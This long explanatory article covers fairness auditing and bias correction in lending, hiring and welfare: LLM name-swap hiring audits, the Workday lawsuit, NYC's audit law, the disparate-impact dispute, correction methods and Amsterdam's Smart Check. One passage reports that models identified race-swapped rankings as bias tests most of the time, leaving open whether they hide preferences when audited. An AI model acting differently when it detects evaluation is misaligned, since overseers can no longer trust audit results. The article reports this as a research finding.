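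Loan files seldom show which borrowers only just qualified, so researchers look for events that change how strict a lender is, such as the bank examinations that Blattner and Nelson used. Even a well-run outcome test would find no bias at a bank that scores everyone by postcode alone, because its borderline customers repay equally often in every group, however many good applicants it overlooks.

A paired test changes one trait and keeps the rest of the application the same, so a consistent difference in responses must come from that trait or from what it suggests to the reader. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces the method to Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who in 2004 reported sending fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively White names got about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of roughly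 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

Paired tests do not require outcome data or real applicants, so missing or misleading records do not affect them. But they cannot detect a rule that harms a group through something the auditor holds constant. For example, a lender that refuses everyone who has spent more than a year out of work will treat a man and a woman with identical histories alike, even if the rule excludes far more women.

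### Gaps that appear by chance

An auditor will rarely measure a gap of exactly zero, even in a system that treats two groups identically. Suppose a lender's true false negative rate is 20% in both groups, and the auditor has data on 100 people in each who would repay. The measured rates will vary from sample to sample:

standard error of one rate = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 4 points

standard error of the gap = √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

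expected size of the gap = 5.7 × √(2/π) ≈ 4.5 points

The expected gap is above zero because the auditor counts a difference in either direction as a gap. The gap will exceed 5 points in about a third of such audits. With 10,000 repayers in each group, the expected gap falls to about 0.45 points.

If an auditor reports the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, adding groups makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance. With 100 repayers in each group and no true differences, the expected gap is about 9 percentage points for five groups and 12 for ten.

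Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising gaps across many groups and found that all of them exaggerate the gaps on average. A model may therefore seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups only because each language has fewer speakers in the data. A developer might then make the model less accurate for everyone to fix a gap that does not exist.

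Their correction uses the variance between groups, for which they could calculate the exaggeration exactly:

expected variance of measured rates = true variance + average sampling variance

The auditor estimates how much variance sampling would produce and subtracts it from the measured variance between groups. For example, if the measured false negative rates are 16% and 24% in two groups of 100 repayers each, the variance between them is 32 squared points. Sampling accounts for about 16 of those, and the remaining 16 correspond to a true gap of about 5.7 points, compared with the measured gap of 8. If the measured rates are 18% and 22%, sampling alone would produce more variance than the auditor measured, so the corrected estimate is zero.

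Auditors often calculate a margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the data they already have. Each new sample adds its own noise to the noise already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract both. They simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups for whom a model worked equally well. The 95% intervals contained the true variance between groups, which was zero, more than 99% of the time when they subtracted both kinds of noise, but never when they left in the noise from resampling.

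Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero, meaning there may be no difference. The oldest age group had only about 15 people, or 0.1% of the test data.

A system can be unfair even when the corrected estimate of the gap between groups is zero. If two groups' true false negative rates were 20% and 25%, an auditor with 100 repayers in each group would find a statistically significant gap only about one time in seven. The auditor would need about 1,100 repayers in each group to find it four times out of five. Leaving out small groups makes the figures more stable, but then nobody checks how the system treats them. A worst-case audit, which looks for the largest gap that a slightly different population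 would produce, is less likely to miss a problem but raises more false alarms.

### When the auditor has to guess who is in which group

US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race except in mortgage lending, so auditors often infer it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six racial or ethnic groups. The auditor can assign each person to the most likely group or use the probabilities as weights, so that someone with an 80% chance of being in group B counts as 0.8 of a member of B.

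Either approach can get the gap badly wrong. Take 2,000 people who would repay a loan. For half of them, surname and address imply an 80% chance of belonging to group B and a 20% chance of belonging to group A, and for the other half the chances are reversed. The lender refuses 36% of the first half and 24% of the second. At least two policies would produce exactly these records:

| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap using weights | Gap using likeliest group |
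|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 40% of B and 20% of A, wherever they live | 20 points | 7.2 points | 12 points |
| Refuses by surname and address, whatever the group | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 12 points |

The weights estimate the gap correctly if group membership affects decisions only through surname and address. If the lender also treats members of group B worse than their neighbours with similar names, the weights understate the gap. Without assumptions about how group membership affects decisions, the true gap in these records could be anywhere from 28 points in group B's favour to 52 points against it.

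*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) proposes a limit on this error that depends on two quantities the auditor must choose. In its simulations, modest ranges for those quantities covered the true error even in fairly extreme conditions. An auditor still needs some reason to think a particular lender falls within those ranges, such as a sample of applicants who have stated their own race.

### Language models and applicants' names

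Language models suit paired tests because an auditor can easily give them thousands of applications. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Both candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers showed each of 14 models one candidate at a time and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether that person should get a phone interview.

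OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the other pairs, it chose the White-coded name 953 times and the Black-coded name 443 times:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

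Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers' efforts to align their models first overcorrected the old bias and then brought the models closer to neutrality. Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the contrast between generations depends on that model alone. A model's size may matter as well as its age. A small Llama model from Meta had the largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, while a larger one released four months later had no clear gap.

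Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the result of a bias audit depends on how the auditor puts the question. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. To see whether this happens in other settings, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 preplanned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

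A null result is informative only if the audit could have found a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added disparities of known size to some of the medical rankings. Their method estimated a disparity of 0.5 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish a disparity of 0.1 from zero. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty as large as the one in the aid study for hiring rankings, but not for lending or medical care.

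The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The first candidate on a list gained 0.11 places on average. In standard deviations, this effect was about twice the largest difference between demographic groups, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that it is larger.

When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked later what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, without any prompting. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, and described those requests as bias tests just as often. The equal rankings therefore don't show whether models hide their preferences when they notice an audit.

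To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the candidates different qualifications, balanced so that each racial group had strong and weak applications equally often. The models' responses then identified it as a fairness test, without being prompted, only 2% of the time. This balance is easy to lose. In one side experiment, new wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black-coded names by 0.32 points, but those names had weaker applications in this sample. The effect almost vanished after the researchers corrected for that.

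### How far the audits disagree

Neither audit found a model released since 2024 that significantly disfavours Black-coded names, but their results differ on whether such models favour these names. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran measured a gap of 0.2 points against Black-coded names, with a margin of error from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 in their favour. That range excludes an average advantage of a point or more, which Gao and colleagues found in several models. But the 0.2-point figure pools five models, and only Qwen3.5-397B appears in both audits. The applications also differed, since Vohra and Ravikiran based theirs on 12 CVs. When their models gave ratings instead of decisions, Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, which is the same direction as in the other audit but not statistically significant after the correction.

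Yes-or-no questions may also fail to reveal bias. In *Can AI Judge You?*, one model's average score for a software engineer fell from 72 to 59.5 out of 100 when the researchers removed three required qualifications from the CV, yet the model shortlisted every version. If removing required qualifications doesn't change a model's answer, changing the candidate's name is unlikely to change it either, even if the model is biased.

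That audit, from November 2026, covered four models whose weights anyone can download, including one that Gao and colleagues had also tested. It found no significant overall difference between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes or tribes and other surnames. But on one weakened CV, a model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, while other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The order of candidates mattered again, but here the models favoured those who came later. For two of the four, the stronger of two CVs won less than half the time when it came first. Auditors therefore have to test the effect of order in each system, since they cannot assume its direction.

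These results all concern names, but *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) labelled candidates explicitly, for example as "Black or African American", and asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to each. Phrases in the job advertisement such as "seamless cultural fit" sharply lowered the scores of non-White candidates, and language that stressed competition and dominance lowered women's scores. The explicit labels were the main cause of these drops.

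Real CVs seldom state a person's race, and larger models may behave differently. The models may also have predicted, perhaps correctly, that such an employer would treat the candidate badly, though a job-matching service that acted on that prediction would still steer people away from jobs. Even with these caveats, finding no bias when race is signalled by names does not guarantee finding none with other cues. Averages can also hide opposite effects. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 audit with more than 360,000 randomised CVs, in which leading models of the time gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women.

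### The Workday case

In these audits, researchers tested models directly with prompts they had written. Testing a hiring system from outside is much harder, as a lawsuit against Workday shows. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the plaintiffs, who sued in 2023, allege that the company's screening tools discriminate against Black, female, disabled and older applicants.

On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the recent additions to the lawsuit against Workday, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California's anti-discrimination law can cover applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software violates federal disability law by screening people out based on signs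 of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

In the ruling, the court did not decide whether the software discriminates against anyone or whether applicants may sue together as a class. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

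On November 10, Workday asked the court to reject the proposed classes and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Its arguments are largely about missing evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. Each employer chooses which features to switch on, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Comparing rates between groups requires knowing whom the software scored and which group each person belongs to, and both are in dispute.

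Workday also argues that plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because people join such a lawsuit after employers turn them down. Determining whether the software raised the rejection rate would require data on all applicants, including those who succeeded.

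Workday also argues that recruiters, not software, decide whom to reject. How much this matters depends on how closely recruiters follow the software. In an experiment that Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite, 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. Even when the AI was moderately biased, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

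### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares groups by sex, race and combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law does not set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet, and it does not require testing for bias by age or disability.

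The calculation is vulnerable to chance because it compares each group with whichever did best in the sample. Suppose a tool selects 20% of applicants from each of two groups, and the auditor has 100 applicants from each. The lower measured rate will typically be about 80% of the higher one, and in roughly four audits out of ten it will fall below 80%, which often counts as a sign of discrimination in US law. The city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids the noisiest ratios but leaves those groups unexamined. The rules also forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex.

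Few employers seem to publish audits. In 2024, Lucas Wright and co-authors reported finding audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers they checked. This does not prove that the rest broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a bad result can also stop using the tool instead of publishing, so the published audits probably give too favourable a picture. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that New York City's enforcement was ineffective.

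### The dispute over disparate impact

In US employment law, a gap in selection rates matters mainly as evidence of disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma and a test score, neither related to the work. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, in 1991. Applicants must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

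The federal government now wants to narrow disparate-impact claims. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published a memo, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court later held that the city had discriminated by doing so.

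The Justice Department memo covered in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) keeps a narrow form of disparate-impact liability, although the article describes the memo as declaring such liability unconstitutional. A disparity would count only as a sign of probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the memo presumes that aptitude tests and background checks do. Applicants would need to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and provide evidence of an alternative that works equally well. For a hiring algorithm, much of that evidence belongs to the employer or the vendor.

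*EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (Husch Blackwell, 2026) explains that the memo does not change Title VII or bind the courts. Applicants can still sue under federal and state law. A group of former EEOC leaders responded that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination. They called disparate impact one of the few legal checks on automated hiring and warned that the memo would encourage employers to use AI tools without testing whether they predict job performance. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a reply that the memo misdescribes what applicants already have to prove (Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) reprints their abstract).

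Federal agencies are still acting on the narrower view. The Justice Department says the memo helps carry out Executive Order 14281, the 2025 order against disparate-impact liability, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has changed its lending rule in the same direction. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines on employee selection, which tell employers how to show that a test is related to the job, and the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the agency expected to take final action in November. Also that July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workforces. Those reports cover employees, not rejected applicants, so they can't show by themselves whether a screening tool is biased, but they help identify where to investigate.

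Employers must now decide whether to keep testing their tools for unintended bias. An employer that finds a gap and ignores it may lose a disparate-impact case, while one that changes its decisions because of race may face a disparate-treatment claim. In the New Haven case, the Supreme Court required a "strong basis in evidence" that the city would otherwise have been liable. A 5-point gap among 100 qualified people in each group would fall far short of that standard, since chance alone produces a gap at least that large in about four in ten audits.

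## How bias is corrected

A lender that finds a gap between two groups has to know the cause before choosing a remedy, because a correction that suits one cause can worsen bias that comes from another.

| Cause | Remedy | A correction that can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed label, such as health costs in place of illness | Predict something closer to the real goal | Adding features that help the model reproduce the label's errors |
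| Thin data on one group | Collect more records or more informative features | Lowering the group's threshold, which adds defaults without showing who would repay |
| Missing outcomes for refused people | Accept some of them and see what happens | Equalising error rates among accepted people only |
| Feedback from earlier decisions | Adjust for how often the system looked, or use independent records | Retraining on the system's own records |
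| Conditions that changed after training | Re-estimate the scores on recent data | Keeping a correction fitted to the old population |

Bias can come from a single question on a form. De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, give the example of a health model that asks patients whether they have a "red rash", a symptom that is informative only for some skin colours. The developer has to ask a better question, because giving patients with dark skin more weight in training would not make their answers more informative.

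Most correction methods leave the cause alone and change the model instead.

### Reweighting the training data

Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed giving each training record a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually has it. Suppose the lender knows every outcome for the 2,000 people in groups A and B. Half belong to each group, and 70% repay overall.

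| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 800 | 35% | 40% | 0.875 | 700 |
| A, defaulted | 200 | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 300 |
| B, repaid | 600 | 35% | 30% | 1.167 | 700 |
| B, defaulted | 400 | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 300 |

The lender then trains its model as usual, except that a default in group A counts as one and a half defaults. Both groups now appear to repay 70% of the time.

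These weights do not guarantee equal decisions. If the model can distinguish the groups, the weights multiply the odds of repayment by 0.58 in group A and by 1.56 in group B. An applicant from group A who scored 0.90 now scores 0.84, and one from group B who scored 0.70 now scores 0.78. Nobody crosses the threshold of 0.8, so the lender still accepts 60% of group A and 20% of group B. The new scores are also wrong if the original gap was real, because applicants from group B who score 0.78 still repay only 70% of the time.

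### Training under a constraint

A lender can instead build the fairness requirement into training. Agarwal and co-authors (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, do this by putting a price on violations. To reach demographic parity, the lender pretends that each loan in group A costs it an extra t units and that each loan in group B earns it an extra t:

1. Find the most profitable rule with t at zero.
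2. Measure the gap in acceptance rates.
3. If group A's rate is higher, raise t and train again on the altered profits.
4. Repeat until the gap is small, then combine the rules found along the way.

The threshold becomes (4 + t) / 5 for group A and (4 − t) / 5 for group B:

| t | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | A accepted | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 40% | 30% |
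| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0% | 30% |

No single rule accepts every group at the same rate, because many applicants share the same score. The lender can accept 30% of each group by applying the second rule to a random three-quarters of applicants and the third rule to the rest.

In this example the lender needs to know every applicant's group. A more flexible version uses group membership only during training, and the finished model decides from the other features. It will then favour features that are common in group B, so some members of group A who have those features will benefit and some members of group B who lack them will not.

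### Adjusting thresholds afterwards

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the model as it is and change only the decisions. Their method for equalised odds starts with the share of repayers and defaulters that each possible threshold would accept:

| Threshold | Repayers, A | Defaulters, A | Repayers, B | Defaulters, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 47.5% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
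| 0.90 | 70% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 87.5% | 50% | 41.7% | 12.5% |

The lender picks the most profitable pair of acceptance rates that it can achieve in both groups, using a lottery where a rate falls between two thresholds. Here that means accepting 33% of repayers and 7% of defaulters in each group. In group A, the lender lends to a random 278 of the 400 people who score 0.95. In group B, it lends to all 200 who score 0.90 and to a random 26 of the 100 who score 0.70.

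Equalised odds now holds, but the lender has lost about 41% of its profit. Group B has gained only 26 loans, while group A has lost 322. Most of the equality comes from refusing good borrowers in group A.

The method works on any finished model, including one that the lender bought and cannot retrain. Its main drawback is that the lender has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

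### Many groups, or unknown ones

Correcting scores for two groups can leave them inaccurate for smaller groups within those two. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, calibrates scores for many overlapping groups at once. For each group and score level in turn, the algorithm compares the average score with the average outcome. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it shifts those people's scores by the difference. It repeats these checks until every group passes.

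In an earlier example, a model gave a score of about 0.74 to 400 people who had recently moved, of whom 100 were soldiers. Since 85% of the soldiers repaid, the algorithm raises their scores by 11 points. It then finds that the civilians' scores are 4 points too high and lowers them. Each shift reduces the average squared error by

share of people shifted × (size of shift)²

Multicalibration makes predictions more accurate as it proceeds, whereas a constraint usually makes them less accurate. The process must stop because the error cannot fall below zero. Multicalibration does not equalise acceptance rates or error rates, and it can check only groups that are identifiable in the data and large enough to give a reliable average. For example, the scores would stay at 0.74 if the records did not show who was a soldier.

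Multicalibration post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's predictions to improve calibration within subgroups, may not be needed. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen et al., 2024) found that models with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well calibrated for subgroups already. Post-processing helped mainly with models that were poorly calibrated to begin with.

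*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) considers a developer who does not know which group anyone belongs to. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can still predict poorly for a minority. But if a group makes up at least 20% of the population, its average error cannot exceed the average error of the 20% of people with the largest errors. Reducing that average therefore limits the error of every group of at least that size, whoever belongs to it.

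One method of correcting bias sets a cut-off and, during training, ignores anyone for whom the model's error is below it. Everyone else influences training in proportion to how far the error exceeds the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, a person with an error of 0.2 has no influence, and a person with an error of 1.0 has seven times as much as a person with an error of 0.4. In a test of autocomplete software, the method made minority users more satisfied.

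Lending is a harder case because some of the people with the largest prediction errors were just unlucky. If a borrower with a 95% chance of repaying falls ill and defaults, her error is very large, though no model could have predicted the default. The method still gives her great influence, as it does anyone whose record contains a mistake.

### Which method works best

After 2016, hundreds of papers proposed methods meant to improve on threshold adjustment. Cruz and Hardt tested whether they did, using thousands of models, in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). At every level of equality in error rates, threshold adjustment on the best available model was at least as accurate as any other method they could run.

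Cruz and Hardt traced the earlier claims to two mistakes. Some papers had compared methods built on different underlying models, so a new method could score better because its model predicted better. Others had compared methods that allowed gaps of different sizes between groups, and allowing a larger gap makes high accuracy easier to achieve. To remove both differences, they reset each corrected model's group thresholds to maximise accuracy, which shows how good the model would be with no correction.

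A second 2024 comparison, *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh et al.), found that most correction methods did about equally well if researchers tuned the settings of each one. A ranking of methods can therefore reflect the effort that went into tuning.

Both comparisons count errors against recorded outcomes, so they show which method best equalises a statistic when the records are right. They give little evidence of how the methods would perform for a lender whose records are flawed, or one that never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

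The choice of fairness criterion affects how long a correction lasts. Asiaee and Aryan proved that equalised odds still holds when only the base rates change. A lender that relies on demographic parity or predictive parity will usually have to reset its thresholds after such a change.

### Correcting language models

An employer that uses a language model usually can't retrain it, so the obvious remedy is to ask it to be fair. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested two instructions on models from the Llama 2, GPT-4 and earlier generations in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They showed the models 120 real CVs under different names or pronouns and asked whether to hire the candidate, how qualified they were and what to pay them. One instruction told the model to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly, and the other asked it to give reasons.

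Without either instruction, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, though most offered women slightly less pay. Neither instruction reliably reduced these differences. Asking for reasons did make the models stricter with everyone, lowering the hiring rate by 15% to 40%.

The way Gerszberg and colleagues measure bias may hide some improvement. Their score is one minus the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. With 3,000 answers for each gender, gaps of 10 and 5 percentage points both score almost exactly 1, so an instruction that halved the gap would appear to have almost no effect.

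Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions against bias that had worked in simple tests stopped working when the researchers added details of a real vacancy, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias.

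The researchers then changed the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. They compared the average numbers for texts that signalled different races or genders, and the difference gave them a direction that stood for the trait. While the model read a CV, they set its position along that direction to a fixed neutral value:

new representation = old representation + (neutral value − current value) × direction

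If CVs with White-coded names average 3 along the direction and those with Black-coded names average 1, the correction sets every CV's value to 2. It leaves the rest of the representation unchanged, including the candidate's experience. This reduced the gaps to under 1% in most tests and below 2.5% in all of them, with little loss of general ability.

On this evidence, editing the representations works much better than instructing the model. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of most commercial models do not have. The edit also covers only the traits someone thought to look for. Both papers tested models that are now at least a year old, so an employer would need to repeat the comparison on its own system and job advertisements.

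### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried a bias correction on real welfare applicants. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

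The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, states that the model's output was only advisory and that several employees reviewed a flagged application before anyone made a final decision.

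The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
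| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. The last row shows a disadvantage for Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the flags they received were mistakes.

Equalising the city's chosen measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, would not have protected individuals equally from wrongful flags. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 26% of the Dutch ones.

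The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

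To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to others, and it did the reverse among applications that had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

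In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The system was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Two accounts of the pilot disagree about the model's accuracy. Lighthouse Reports found that the model sent more people for investigation and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more detailed, although its journalists never saw individual records. They designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its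 earlier results.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. If the true rates were 50% in the training cases and 7% among applicants, and nothing else differed, then by Bayes' rule an applicant who scored 0.56 would have only a 9% chance of deserving investigation. A higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags.

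The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% difference would then be a gap of 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The labels were also unreliable, since the city admitted that deciding what deserved investigation was partly subjective. Reweighting could not correct those labels or supply outcomes for people nobody had investigated.

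Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, but he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project for that reason, and the city council later agreed. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

In March 2022, an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This objection would have applied even to a model with equal error rates across groups.

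### Using the protected trait

Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, yet its errors differed by nationality. Deleting a protected trait from the data leaves other features that stand in for it and makes the resulting bias harder to find. Every method described here except the one from Hashimoto and co-authors requires data on people's groups, at least during training or testing.

In the United States, a lender that sets different thresholds by race or sex risks a claim of disparate treatment. EU data protection law forbids organisations to hold or otherwise process special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age, unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for correcting bias, but only for developers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring.

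A new law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced that exception in July 2026. The text now in force is Article 4a of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It covers developers and users of all AI systems, where bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. An organisation that relies on it has to meet these conditions:

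- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the organisation applies up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
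- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The European Commission had proposed to require only that the processing be "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary". EU data protection authorities objected in January 2026, the National Law Review reported, and lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

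Two of the conditions are hard to reconcile with what happened in Amsterdam. The city's correction seemed to have worked before the pilot, and an organisation that deletes its data at that point can't detect whether the bias returns. The ban on sharing also prevents outside auditors from seeing individual records, so they would have to send their tests to the organisation, as the journalists did. Adjusting thresholds requires knowing each applicant's group for as long as the system runs, which a permission that ends once the bias is corrected may not allow.

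For most systems, Article 4a only gives permission and explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. Another article requires developers of high-risk systems to look for it, but the same law postponed many high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Looking beyond the model

Narayanan argues that correcting models usually treats a symptom, and hiring software is one of his main examples. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers check whether its tool predicts job performance. When journalists tested one product that scores video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background raised a candidate's score. Such a tool could treat every group equally and still be useless for predicting job performance. Narayanan calls correcting its bias "a bandage for a bandage" if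 employers buy it to avoid admitting that their hiring process does not work.

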